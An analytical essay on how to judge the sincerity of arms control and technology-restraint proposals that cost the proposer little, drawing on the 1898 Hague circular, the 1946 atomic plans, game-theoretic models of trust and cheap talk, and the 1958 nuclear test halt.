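# Judging the sincerity of arms control and AI restraint proposals that cost the proposer little

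## What a restraint proposal is and how its burden is counted

A restraint proposal is an offer by a state or company to its rivals to ban, cap, freeze or delay a weapon or technology. Russia made one to the other great powers in 1898. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged them for most of the Cold War, and since 2025 governments and companies have made them about artificial intelligence. Many of these offers would place a small burden on the proposer and a large one on the rival, and the rival has to judge whether the proposer is sincere.

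A restraint proposal may aim at a treaty or at a moratorium, a temporary halt that one side declares or several sides agree on. Any side can end its moratorium without breaking a treaty. Much of the argument over both treaties and moratoriums concerns verification, which is how the parties check each other's compliance.

Winston Churchill, then Britain's Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the problem as a fable in a speech on 24 October 1928. In the text reproduced by the International Churchill Society, the animals in a zoo hold a disarmament conference. The Rhinoceros wants to ban teeth but keep horns, which are "mainly defensive weapons". The Lion and the Tiger defend teeth and claws. The Bear wants to ban both teeth and horns and let quarrelling animals give each other a good hug, which makes the Turkey panic. Churchill was defending his own side when he told the story, in reply to critics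 of a new Anglo-French understanding on armaments.

Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat who had headed the League of Nations' disarmament office, used a shorter version at the Geneva disarmament conference of 1932. The Soviet foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov, had just proposed "total and general disarmament". In Madariaga's reply, as reported in TIME's *The Bear's Plan*, the lion looks at the eagle and calls for an end to talons, the tiger looks at the elephant and calls for an end to tusks, and the bear finally suggests abolishing everything except the universal embrace. Litvinov's terms, like the bear's, were the same for everyone but did not require an equal sacrifice.

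The fable leaves out that a bear that would win every fight by hugging has good reason to want its plan adopted and no reason to break it afterwards. The turkey is right to refuse but would be wrong to conclude that the bear is bluffing.

### Three questions inside "is it sincere?"

Asking whether an offer is sincere can mean asking whether the proposer wants it accepted, whether the proposer would comply, or whether the stated reason is the real one. The answers often differ. The bear wants its offer accepted and would comply, but its talk of peace hides its real reason. A government that sincerely abhors a weapon might sign a ban and later cheat because it had come to fear that its rival was cheating.

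Game theory has names for two of these situations. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides prefer mutual restraint to an arms race, but each would most like to arm in secret while the other holds back. Each side therefore doubts the other's compliance, and inspection can help. In Deadlock, at least one side prefers the arms race to any agreement on offer, so it does not want its proposals accepted, and better inspection does not help. Evangelista (1990) applied this distinction to the Soviet-American talks of the mid-1950s in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*. By May 1955 the two governments were close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty, but the talks still failed. Evangelista concluded from declassified American documents that Washington did not favour an agreement at the time. An observer who mistook the talks for a Prisoner's Dilemma would have kept looking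 for a better control system.

For a negotiator, a sincere proposer wants its offer accepted and would keep to it if others did. This definition leaves out motive because states can sign useful treaties with selfish rivals, and a selfish interest in restraint may last longer than a noble one. Motive matters mainly for predicting how the proposer will behave later. A government that wants a freeze because it is short of money may lose interest once it has money again.

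### The ledger

A proposal's burden on a party is what that party would lose if the proposal took effect. This depends on what the party holds now, what it plans to build, what else could do the same job, what inspectors would learn, and how fast the party could resume the restricted activity.

The value a party forgoes includes both its current holdings and its plans, so a country with no missiles but a large missile programme gives up a great deal under a missile ban. That value is lower if the party can resume quickly. A party that could restart production within a month gives up much less than one that would need ten years. Breakout, a quick return to the banned activity after leaving or breaking an agreement, is therefore easier for some parties than for others, and this difference should be counted before anyone signs.

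Exposure is the burden that outsiders most easily miss. On 21 July 1955, at Geneva, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft fly over their territory to check that neither was preparing for war. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists this "Open Skies" offer as a failed attempt at great-power cooperation. The terms were the same for both sides, but Soviet society was far more closed than American society, so Soviet leaders had more to lose from aerial photography. The political scientist Joseph Nogee, in *The diplomacy of disarmament* (1960), thought the Soviet fear of strict inspection was justified because the West would gain more from penetrating Soviet secrecy than the Soviet Union would gain in return.

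With the value forgone already adjusted for speed of resumption, the sum is

burden = value forgone − value of substitutes + exposure

Suppose two sides would each give up a weapon worth 10 to them, in arbitrary units. Side A has other weapons that can do most of what the banned one does, and few secrets near the sites inspectors would visit. Side B depends on the banned weapon and keeps other secrets in the buildings inspectors would visit.

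Side A: 10 − 8 + 1 = 3

Side B: 10 − 2 + 4 = 12

B's burden is four times A's under the same ban. Six points of the nine-point gap come from substitutes and three from exposure, so less intrusive inspection would narrow the gap but not close it.

Each side's decision depends on its burden and on what it gains from the other's restraint. If that gain is worth 8 to each side, A ends up 5 better off and B 4 worse off. A then wants its proposal accepted and B refuses it, though neither is being dishonest. Dropping inspection would cut B's burden to 8, but B would then only break even, and neither side could check on the other. A would do better to offer B something extra or to widen the ban to include some of A's own substitutes.

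Nobody can fill in these numbers precisely. Nogee asked how many soldiers equal one nuclear-armed missile, and whether police and trained reservists count as part of an army, and found that years of expert study had produced no satisfactory answer. The ledger is still useful for finding where two sides' burdens differ and for catching entries a proposer has left out.

### The tsar's freeze of 1898

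On 24 August 1898 Count Muraviev, the Russian foreign minister, handed the foreign envoys in St Petersburg a circular in the name of Tsar Nicholas II. It invited their governments to a conference on "the maintenance of universal peace and a possible reduction of excessive armaments", as The Spectator's *News of the Week* quoted it a few days later. The history blog 239 Days quotes a passage in which Muraviev complained of weapons "destined tomorrow to lose all value in consequence of some fresh discovery".

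The detailed programme that followed in January 1899 was more modest. Its opening articles, reprinted in Econlib's *Part III, Note A, The Czar and Disarmament*, called for a fixed term in which no power would increase its forces or military budget, and for a ban on new firearms and more powerful powders. Hawkins (1986), in *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899*, stresses that Russia wanted to stop the growth of armaments while leaving existing levels and the balance of power unchanged.

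Nine years later, a London newspaper's correspondent in St Petersburg published one explanation of the circular's origin and timing, which Wairarapa Age's *New Light on the Peace Conference* (1907) summarised for readers in New Zealand. By Easter 1898 Germany and France had finished re-equipping their armies with improved artillery, while Russia and Austria still faced that expense. The Russian war minister, General Kuropatkin, pointed out that if both bought the new guns, the balance between them would not change, and he suggested a private understanding that neither would buy. Sergei Witte, the finance minister, objected that Austria would refuse and would take the offer as evidence that Russia was short of money. He proposed asking all the powers to economise instead. The story deserves some caution because it flatters Witte and comes from one journalist, but it fits the articles on firearms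 and budgets well.

If the account is right, the burden on the Russian army was small. Russia gave up almost nothing against Austria, because the new guns would only have given it parity at a higher price. A freeze for a fixed term also left Russia free to buy the guns later with the money it had saved. The burden was greater against Germany, whose batteries would have had the better gun for as long as the freeze lasted.

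At sea Russia had more to lose. The Times' *The Russian Naval Programme*, published that May, reported an extra credit of 90 million roubles for warships, including three new battleships of 12,675 tons each. The money came from Witte's budget surpluses, so the government was not simply bankrupt. A freeze on naval budgets would have cut into its plans unless the powers exempted sums already voted. The common reading of the proposal as a poor country's trick is based on the guns and leaves out this naval spending.

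Other governments weighed what the proposal would mean for them. The American Secretary of State, Day, replied on 14 September in *Mr. Day to Mr. Hitchcock* that the war with Spain made reductions impracticable, and that American forces, even on a war footing, were far smaller than those the European powers would accept in peacetime. For a country in that position, a freeze at present levels meant keeping its forces inferior. The Spectator remarked in January 1899 that the Austrians, by contrast, would benefit most from a freeze, but that even they called the proposals unpractical. One Viennese paper reasoned that Russia must be expecting a war soon, or it would not be so anxious to prevent one. Witte had foreseen something like this reaction. A government may reject a proposal that would burden it little if it cannot see why the proposal was made.

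Contemporaries disagreed at once about whether Russia wanted its proposal accepted. Auckland Star's *International Disarmament* carried cables from Berlin in which German Socialists called the circular a Russian trick and the North German Gazette praised it as noble philanthropy. A two-sentence cable in Evening Post's *The Tsar's Disarmament Scheme* reported that the warm welcome had disconcerted the Russian government, which was stopping its own newspapers from discussing the subject. That is thin evidence, but it fits what happened at the conference. The Russian historian Istyagin writes that the government abandoned its own disarmament project there and turned to the laws of war, after it had made its political and propaganda gains and met resistance from its partners. After the war with Japan, the tsar opposed any limit on armaments in principle.

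The 26 countries at The Hague agreed on no arms reductions. They did sign conventions on the peaceful settlement of disputes and on land warfare, and adopted declarations against asphyxiating gases, expanding bullets and dropping projectiles from balloons, according to an anniversary note by Scientific Russia. The conference produced these agreements even though Russia's stated motive was probably not its main one and nobody ever found out whether it would have complied with a freeze.

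### The two atomic plans of 1946

In 1946 the United States had the atomic bomb and the Soviet Union was working to build one. The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission that January, and each of the two governments submitted a plan to it.

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own every plant producing fissionable fuel, whether for power or bombs, and have full rights of inspection and licensing. His plan drew on an earlier American study, the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear abolition scenarios* sets out that report's provisions for the transition. Andrei Gromyko, speaking for the Soviet government, called for an immediate and unconditional ban on making and using atomic weapons. Nogee describes both plans and the objections to them. The two proposals differ greatly in the burdens they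 would have placed on their proposers.

| Entry | Baruch's plan | The Soviet ban |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings | The United States hands over plants and bombs in stages. The Soviet Union has none. | The United States gives up its bombs at once. The Soviet Union has none. |
| Plans | The Soviet Union gives up its bomb project and a nationally owned atomic industry. | The Soviet Union promises not to build a bomb, and nobody checks. |
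| Substitutes | The Soviet Union keeps the larger army. | The Soviet Union keeps the larger army, and the United States loses the weapon that offsets it. |
| Exposure | Foreign officials own and inspect plants inside a closed country. | None for either side. |
| Resumption | The United States can take back plants on its own soil. The Soviet Union starts from very little. | The United States still knows how to build a bomb. The Soviet Union can carry on in secret. |

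Nogee observed that international ownership would have required a greater sacrifice from the United States, since it had facilities to hand over and the Soviet Union did not. That is correct if only facilities are counted, but the plan's other burdens explain why Moscow still refused. Baruch's plan would have permanently barred Soviet scientists from the research needed to make a bomb, while the Americans would have kept the knowledge they already had. The Acheson-Lilienthal report acknowledged that if the arrangement broke down during the transition, the United States could seize the facilities still on its territory and "prepare for atomic warfare".

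Gromyko said he objected to the authority itself, because a majority on its board would decide the fate of Soviet industry and the Soviet people could not count on that majority's goodwill. Washington objected to the ban the Soviets proposed because the United States would have had to scrap its arsenal in return for a promise that no one could verify. In effect, each side asked the other to give up its advantage first. The Americans would have given up their bombs, and the Soviets their secrecy and their chance of catching up.

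Nogee saw no need to question Baruch's sincerity, because the plan would have served American interests well if Moscow had accepted it. He was less sure that Congress would have accepted it. A delegate may want other states to accept a proposal that his own legislature would refuse to honour, so it helps to specify whose sincerity is being judged.

### The joker

Both plans also contained a clause that the other side was sure to refuse. Nogee called such a clause the "joker" and developed the idea further with John Spanier in *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962). Nogee argued that every plan from either side combined proposals that would please the public with at least one feature that the opponent could not accept. When the opponent rejected the package, the proposer could accuse it of opposing disarmament altogether.

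The Soviet ban and Baruch's plan each contained a joker, a feature the other side was sure to reject. The Soviet ban had no workable controls. Baruch's plan required the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto over punishing violators, and everyone knew that Moscow would not allow any change to the veto.

A hard condition is not always a joker, and Nogee's treatment of the veto offers two good tests for telling them apart. He asked whether the plan needed the clause to work, and found that it did not, because the Acheson-Lilienthal report had managed without it and the United Nations Charter already allowed states to act against a violator in self-defence. He also asked whether the proposer ever offered to trade the clause away, as it might have done with a bargaining chip. The United States never did. Inspection, by contrast, easily passes the first test, since a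 ban that nobody can check gives little protection to those who keep it.

Even when a clause fails both tests, the proposer's intent remains uncertain. Nogee acknowledged that some jokers were meant for bargaining and that others were left over from unresolved disputes within a government. He also thought the pattern was clearer in Soviet proposals than in Western ones. Evangelista's documents, which Nogee could not have seen in 1960, make that contrast look weaker for 1955.

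A proposer could also move the joker from one part of a package to another. For years the Soviet Union demanded that the great powers all cut their forces by a third, which would have preserved its lead in manpower. On 10 May 1955 it switched to the West's ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million men each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, but added a condition that all military bases on foreign soil be closed, which would have meant the end of NATO. The following year the United States rejected the ceilings it had once favoured and set its own at 2.5 million. Its delegate, Harold Stassen, argued that the Soviets had taken the number without the conditions that came with it. An observer who tracked only the troop figures would have seen the sides drawing together, which is why Nogee warned against reading the parts of a package in isolation.

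This was worth the trouble only because the public was watching as well as the diplomats. After Hiroshima, people in many countries wanted the bomb abolished, and both superpowers were competing for their allegiance. General Assembly resolutions bound nobody, but an unfavourable vote was a propaganda defeat, so delegates aimed their committee speeches at the public rather than at each other. A later essay on the Geneva nuclear and space talks, in the Nautilus Institute's collection, says both superpowers published proposals that each knew the other would refuse. Moscow used the talks to divide Western governments from one another and from their own publics. Western governments also benefited from the stalemate, because negotiations reassured voters and, as long as no agreement came, nobody had to decide whether to trust the Soviets.

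Such offers carry little expected burden because the burden falls due only if the other side accepts. If side B in the example had proposed the ban that would burden it by 12, with a joker that cut the chance of acceptance to one in a hundred, its expected burden would have been 0.12. The offer would be close to what theorists call cheap talk, a statement that carries no burden for the speaker, whether or not it is true. Governments that make such offers still run some risk at home, because their own officials cannot always tell which offers are for show. The Nation's *Gone Nuclear* reports that during the Cold War, Americans who thought nuclear weapons essential to the country's security worried that a disarmament move might turn out to be genuine.

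## What a low-cost offer reveals about the side that makes it

An offer can carry information even when making it requires no sacrifice. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows something the receiver does not, and a receiver whose decision affects them both. They found that a sender who can say anything without penalty can still convey part of the truth, in coarse categories, and can convey more when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

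Suppose a government proposes a ban and its rival must decide how strict inspections should be, on a scale from 0 to 100. The rival wants strictness to match the real risk of cheating, which only the proposer knows, and initially thinks every level of risk equally likely. The proposer wants inspections 10 points laxer than the risk justifies. The rival cannot trust an exact figure, because the proposer would understate it. But the proposer can credibly say whether the risk is above or below 70. The rival then sets inspections at 85 or 35, the middle of each range. A proposer whose risk is exactly 70 would like 60, which is equally far from both. A proposer prefers 35 if its risk is lower than 70 and 85 if it is higher, so it gains nothing by lying. If the proposer wanted inspections 25 points too lax, the rival could not trust even this rough statement and would learn nothing.

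MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* lecture notes describe the two extremes of shared and opposed interests. The sender can reveal everything it knows when both sides want the same outcome, but its messages convey no information when one side's gain is the other's loss.

Promises of restraint are hard to judge because almost any government would like its rival to hold back, whatever it plans to do itself. A government that means to go on arming can say "We will stop if you do" as easily as one that means to stop. By contrast, Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that a threat can reveal resolve even when the speaker gives up nothing to make it, because it changes how other states see the speaker's intentions, and a state that knows this danger will threaten only if it is resolved enough. Friendly words seldom carry that danger, although Witte worried in 1898 that Austria would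 take an offer as a sign of poverty.

A proposer can also let others check its claims. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which the listener can verify a statement, so the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. A government that publishes its stockpile figures and lets inspectors check them has moved partway from cheap talk to disclosure.

### How much trust restraint requires

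The political scientist Andrew Kydd treated arms rivalry as a problem of trust in his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He used "trust" to mean one side's estimate of the probability that the other would rather return restraint than exploit it.

Each side can hold back or arm. Let R be its payoff if both hold back, T if it arms while the other holds back, P if both arm, and S if it holds back while the other arms. A sincere side has R greater than T. An insincere side has T greater than R, and since P is greater than S for everyone, it does better to arm whatever the other does. If a sincere side expects the other to hold back with probability p, its two choices are worth

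holding back: pR + (1 − p)S

arming: pT + (1 − p)P

Holding back is at least as good when p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S), which rearranges to

p ≥ (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

A government that prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome should still arm if it doubts that its rival will hold back. Suppose it values mutual restraint (R) at 10, arming while its rival holds back (T) at 6, mutual arming (P) at 3, and holding back while its rival arms (S) at −5. It loses 8 (P − S) if it trusts a rival that arms, and 4 (R − T) if it arms against a rival that would have held back. It should therefore arm unless it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is at least 8/(8 + 4), or about 0.67.

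Verification can lower the threshold. If inspectors gave early enough warning to raise S from −5 to 2, the threshold would fall to 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. It could then make sense for a government to accept even if it trusted its rival very little.

So far p has stood for the chance that the rival is sincere, but even a sincere rival may arm because it is afraid. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay 2013) derives the same threshold in other notation and shows how far this fear can spread. In its model, each country has a slightly inaccurate estimate of how much military technology favours the attacker. A country arms if its estimate strongly favours the attacker. A country with a somewhat lower estimate arms too, because it knows that its rival may have the higher one, and so does a country with an estimate slightly lower than that. If the threshold is above one half, as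 it is in the example before inspection, this reasoning can extend to even the lowest estimates. Both countries then arm even when each is certain that the other is trustworthy.

Acharya and Ramsay then let the countries talk before choosing. Talk changed nothing when only one side could speak, and under some conditions it failed even when both could. In an earlier model by Baliga and Sjöström, which Acharya and Ramsay discuss, each side was unsure only of the other's private cost of arming, and talk made cooperation more likely. So whether talk helps depends partly on what the two sides are unsure about.

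### Updating on an offer

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is sincere, and the rival proposes a freeze. Sincere rivals would make this offer 90% of the time and insincere ones 80%. Out of 1,000 such rivals, 300 are sincere, and 270 of them make the offer. Of the 700 insincere ones, 560 make it. So 270 of the 830 rivals who make the offer are sincere, and the government's estimate rises only from 30% to about 33%.

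If insincere parties would make the offer only 10% of the time, then 270 sincere and 70 insincere parties make it, and trust rises to 270/340, or 0.79, which is above the threshold of 0.67. The sincere parties behave the same way in both cases. When 90% of sincere parties would make an offer, it can raise trust from 0.3 to the threshold only if no more than about 19% of insincere parties would make it too.

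An offer that sincere and insincere parties make equally often should not change trust. It is not evidence of bad faith, so a government that calls it a trick is claiming more than it knows. Trust should fall only if insincere parties make that sort of offer more often than sincere ones do, which may be true of a package with a joker in it. Refusing to make a popular offer can reveal more than making it. In the first case above, 30 sincere and 140 insincere rivals stay silent, so trust in a silent rival falls to 0.18.

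A costly signal is an act that an insincere party would avoid because it would lose more by the act than it would gain from the deception. The loss to a sincere party matters much less than people suppose. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy sides can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

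*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) gives payoffs for Kydd's two-round version. In the main round, a sincere side gets 2 from mutual restraint, 1 from exploiting the other, 0 if both arm and −1 if the other exploits it. An insincere side gets 2 from exploiting the other and 1 from mutual restraint. The main round follows a trial round with the same payoffs multiplied by the size of the trial.

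In a trial of size 1 with a trust of 0.3, an insincere side that fakes restraint gives up 1 whatever the other side does. In return it gets a 0.3 chance of gaining 2 by exploiting a trusting partner in the main round. That chance is worth only 0.6, so it is better off not faking. A sincere side that holds back in the trial loses 1 if the other side arms but gains 1 if the other side holds back too. Its expected loss is 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4, so the insincere side loses two and a half times as much by the same act. The sincere side's expected gain from mutual restraint in the main round is also 0.6, which exceeds its expected loss, so it goes ahead.

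Restraint in a trial identifies a sincere side completely when the trial's size is between 0.6 and 1.5. In a smaller trial, an insincere side also holds back in order to appear sincere, while a trial above that range is too risky for even a sincere side to hold back. A trial of size 0.5 would still expose a sincere side to a real loss, but it would prove nothing because an insincere side could bear that loss too.

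Scholars known as offensive realists reply that governments must assume the worst about each other and that the middle range seldom exists in practice. In Kydd's model the range exists however low the initial trust, but with these payoffs it runs only from 0.2 to 0.25 when trust is 0.1. Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played for money at Purdue University. They assigned each player sincere or insincere payoffs, told both players the odds that the other was sincere, and varied the size of the trial from 0.2 to 2.

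Sincere players made up less than 60% of those who held back in the trial when it was a fifth the size of the main round, and nearly 85% when it was twice the size. Pairs of sincere players reached mutual restraint in the main round most often after mid-sized trials, as Kydd's theory implies. But when the players knew that only one in three of them was sincere, such pairs failed 60–80% of the time, even after well-sized trials. The experimenters had chosen odds and payoffs to favour cooperation. Students playing for a dollar a round are a poor stand-in for a defence ministry, but a ministry would probably be no less suspicious.

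### Four ways to pay for credibility

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can sink costs by spending money up front, such as by mobilising troops. They can also tie their hands by making a commitment that would hurt them to break, usually because voters or other domestic audiences would punish them. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that the logic ruling out bluffing does not always hold for real leaders.

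Many real acts both sink a cost and tie the hands of the side that takes them. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilisation costs money and also raises the chance of winning a war. In a model that included both effects, bluffing became possible again. A side proposing restraint can sink a cost by scrapping missiles before talks begin, as Mikhail Gorbachev's Soviet government did with some of its forces, or tie its hands with a law that penalises the government for resuming production.

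Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two kinds of cost differ in when the signaller bears them and whether they depend on what it does later, and that combining these differences gives two more kinds. A signaller bears a sunk cost now and never recovers it. It bears a tied-hands cost later, and only if it breaks its word. Installment costs also fall later, but the signaller bears them whatever it does, like the upkeep of a foreign base. It bears a reducible cost now and can recover it by keeping its word.

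Quek's main example of a reducible cost comes from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo, which was a nuisance in peacetime but would have reduced the harm to Americans in a war. Among the last reports Khrushchev received before he wrote to propose a settlement was one from Soviet intelligence that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. For restraint, the equivalent would be a deposit that a government gets back if it complies, or a weapons factory that it pays to convert to civilian work, earning the money back only if the weapons line stays shut.

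In December 2017 Quek recruited 1,707 American adults online and told them that Country X was threatening Country Z with war over a piece of territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, at a level of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and judged how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average scores were:

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
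|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Of the four kinds of cost, only reducible costs were more convincing at a low level than no cost at all. Scores for the other three were slightly lower than with no cost, but the difference could be due to chance. People may read a half-hearted gesture as a sign that the sender was unwilling to make a real one, as Fearon had suspected. Among high costs, installment costs had the weakest effect. Their score did not differ reliably from that of a costless threat, perhaps because people doubt that anyone will keep paying.

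These results may bear on restraint proposals, but they concern threats, and believing a threat is different from believing a proposal. The first column gives another reason for caution. All four groups read about a threat that cost X nothing, yet their scores ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That spread can only come from the wording, and it is larger than the effect of a high cost for every kind except the reducible one.

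People also give costless statements more weight than a strict theorist would advise. In the sunk-cost group, 54% of participants who read about a costless threat found it credible. In two earlier experiments by Quek, in which people played for money, costless threats deterred 51% and 56% of those who received them.

### Why a doubtful motive can go with good compliance

A government that loses little by a deal has little reason to break it. So although the small burden makes its offer weak evidence of its motive, it also makes the government more likely to comply.

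*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that most treaties with good compliance records are shallow, meaning that they require states to do little they would not have done anyway. The paper was answering scholars it called the managerial school, who had found that states mostly keep their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. It compares judging cooperation by compliance to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra that has stopped rehearsing can still make few mistakes if it switches to easier pieces, and governments likewise choose which treaties to sign.

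In one example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each would gain by cheating on a mutual cut. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if a violator faces two periods of retaliation. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishments must last longer. Even permanent retaliation could support a cut of only about 37%.

The strategic arms agreements of the 1970s fit this pattern. The first, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at a time when the United States was building none, let the Soviet Union finish those it had under construction, and allowed both to add missiles on submarines. Its successor, SALT II, would have let each side's nuclear weapons total grow by 50–70%. By contrast, Downs and colleagues call the naval treaty that the great powers signed at Washington in 1922 the most ambitious arms control agreement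 ever and the one with the most compliance problems. Two American aircraft carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%.

Abram and Antonia Chayes, two leading members of the managerial school, held that most treaty violations come from vague wording, weak administration or unforeseen change. They also thought that openness deters deliberate cheating even without punishment, because a state that expects to be caught expects to gain less. Downs and colleagues replied that vague wording does not explain warships built over the limit, and that discovery matters because of how other states respond.

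The hardest cases for their view are the missile, conventional-force and strategic arms treaties from the end of the Cold War, which made deep cuts with no provisions for enforcement. They granted that some deep agreements without enforcement exist, but doubted that these treaties were as deep as they looked, since the Soviet political system that would have built the weapons was disappearing. That is plausible, but it also shows the weakness of depth as a measure, which depends on a guess about what would have happened without a treaty. Nor can anyone count the deeper treaties that governments avoided signing.

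In the earlier example of a ban that burdened side A by 3 and side B by 12, B has reason to question why A proposed it. Suspicious negotiators tend to overlook that once the ban is in force, A has little to gain by cheating, while B has four times as much. A is therefore the safer partner despite its doubtful motive, and it has more need to inspect B than B has to inspect A. This holds only for the activity the ban covers. A may comply fully and spend what it saves on the substitutes that made its burden small.

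### When two types are too few

Many governments do not stay sincere or insincere for long, though the arithmetic of trust sorts them all into those two groups. A government that wants a freeze while it is behind, and will break out once it has caught up, will make the same costly gestures as a lastingly sincere one, because for now both want the freeze. Suppose the initial 0.3 chance that the rival is sincere consists of a 0.2 chance that it is lastingly sincere and a 0.1 chance that it is sincere only for now. After an offer that 90% of both sincere types and 10% of insincere governments would make, the total chance of sincerity rises to 0.79, as before, but the chance of lasting sincerity rises only to 0.53. If a later breakout would do as much harm as immediate cheating, the chance of lasting sincerity is the one to compare with the threshold of 0.67, and it is too low.

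A divided government, such as Nogee suspected behind the Baruch plan, also cannot be treated as a single type. If a rival puts the chance that the minister making an offer is sincere at 0.8 and the chance that the legislature will go along at 0.6, and the two are independent, the rival should compare their product, 0.48, with the threshold. A costly gesture from the minister can raise only the 0.8, so the rival also needs an act that commits the legislature.

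What a state gives up by complying with a treaty also changes while the treaty is in force. Downs and colleagues observed in 1996 that the regime against the spread of nuclear weapons was weakening because the relative cost of such weapons had fallen. A state that signed when it could not afford a bomb gave up little at the time. As bombs became cheaper, it gave up more by complying, even though the text of the treaty had not changed.

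The percentages in the examples are their least well-supported part. To estimate that insincere parties would make an offer 80% of the time, a judge needs past cases in which someone established insincerity from evidence other than the offer. If the judge labelled those governments insincere because of the offers they made, the reasoning is circular. Declassified records of the kind Evangelista used can provide independent evidence, but they usually become available decades after the negotiators had to decide.

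## Nuclear test bans and the timing of an offer

Historians can now read many of the papers behind the nuclear test ban talks and compare what governments said about an offer with what their own officials thought of it. Much of the argument was about timing. A nuclear power usually tests in series. Its laboratories prepare for months, set off a batch of bombs, and may then spend a year or more studying the results. The burden of a halt therefore depends partly on when in this cycle it begins.

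### The Soviet halt of March 1958

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It reserved the right to resume if they kept testing. The Soviet Union had finished its largest test series yet only days earlier, and the United States was about to begin Hardtack, a series of 35 explosions in the Pacific. The Federation of American Scientists' *Cessation of Nuclear Tests?* (1958), written the day of the announcement, mentioned both series and noted that Moscow had not said when its halt would take effect.

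In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, President Eisenhower (1958) questioned the timing of the Soviet offer to stop nuclear tests. He called it "peculiar" that the Soviet Union, having just finished tests "of unprecedented intensity," should promise in bold headlines to stop and add in small type that it might start again.

Eisenhower's own Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, had proposed much the same move a week before the Soviet announcement. Intelligence officials expected Khrushchev to declare a halt within days, and Dulles wanted to act first. He suggested that the President announce, as the Hardtack test series opened, that the United States would hold no tests for two years after it ended. According to the draft announcement Dulles attached to his *Memorandum of Conversation with the President*, the summer's tests would give the country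 a very strong deterrent, so the President saw no early need for more. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, objected, as did the deputy defence secretary and General Twining of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who thought allies might mistake the move for fear. Dulles dropped the idea. *Nuclear Test Ban* (1958) reported that he then disclosed the meeting and said the United States could not adopt a plan merely for propaganda.

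An earlier Soviet offer also complicates Eisenhower's reading. In December 1957 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, proposed that the three nuclear powers stop testing on 1 January 1958, and Eisenhower (1958) replied in *Letter, Dwight D. Eisenhower to Nikolai Bulganin*. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) reports that Soviet physicists first tested an important new hydrogen bomb design in February 1958, so a January halt would have come before the Soviet series and stopped those tests. Moscow could be fairly sure of a refusal, so the December offer proves little about its intentions. But it does show that the Soviet Union had not simply waited until its own tests were over before proposing a halt.

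### Counting the next series

Suppose two sides each hold a series of ten tests every 24 months. The proposer has just finished one and will begin the next in 18 months. Its rival will begin a series next month and finish it five months later. A 12-month halt starting today would cancel none of the proposer's tests and all ten of the rival's. A 24-month halt would cancel ten tests on each side. If the 12-month halt started after the rival finished its series, neither side would lose a test.

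A favourable start date matters a great deal in a short moratorium but very little in a permanent ban. The rival can also offset the proposer's advantage by asking for a later start or a longer term, and the proposer's response will be better evidence of its sincerity than the original date was.

The date of an offer alone is weak evidence because sincere and insincere governments have reason to choose the same one. A government that wants to stop for good must still persuade its generals and weapons designers, who resist least just after getting their results. Bethe's panel, described below, advised Washington in March 1958 that stopping before the end of Hardtack was "undesirable and practically not feasible". A state that has just finished testing may therefore be the most able to stop. Whether it tests again when its next series would have been due is better evidence.

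### Would a ban lock in the American lead?

The Soviet offer would have hurt the United States most in the summer of 1958, but a lasting ban might have favoured the Americans. That March, a National Security Council working group under the physicist Hans Bethe expected the United States to be ahead in nearly every weight class of warhead by the end of the year. The group thought the Soviet Union would probably improve faster after that, because it was behind, and that both countries would approach the same practical limits if testing went on indefinitely. In April the President's science advisers concluded that a ban would preserve a lead that further testing would erase, and they urged an agreement as soon as possible after the Hardtack tests.

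The opposing case rested on what each country needed. Bethe's group pointed out that the United States wanted missiles with a range of 1,500 miles, while the Soviet Union apparently needed only about 1,000, so American warheads had to be lighter. The United States also relied more on small nuclear weapons to offset larger communist armies. By the end of 1958 Soviet designers would probably have warheads for most of their major military needs, while the Americans would still want better ones for submarines and missile defence. The group could not agree whether a ban would be a net military gain or loss. Strauss and senior Pentagon officials thought the United States could keep its superiority only by testing.

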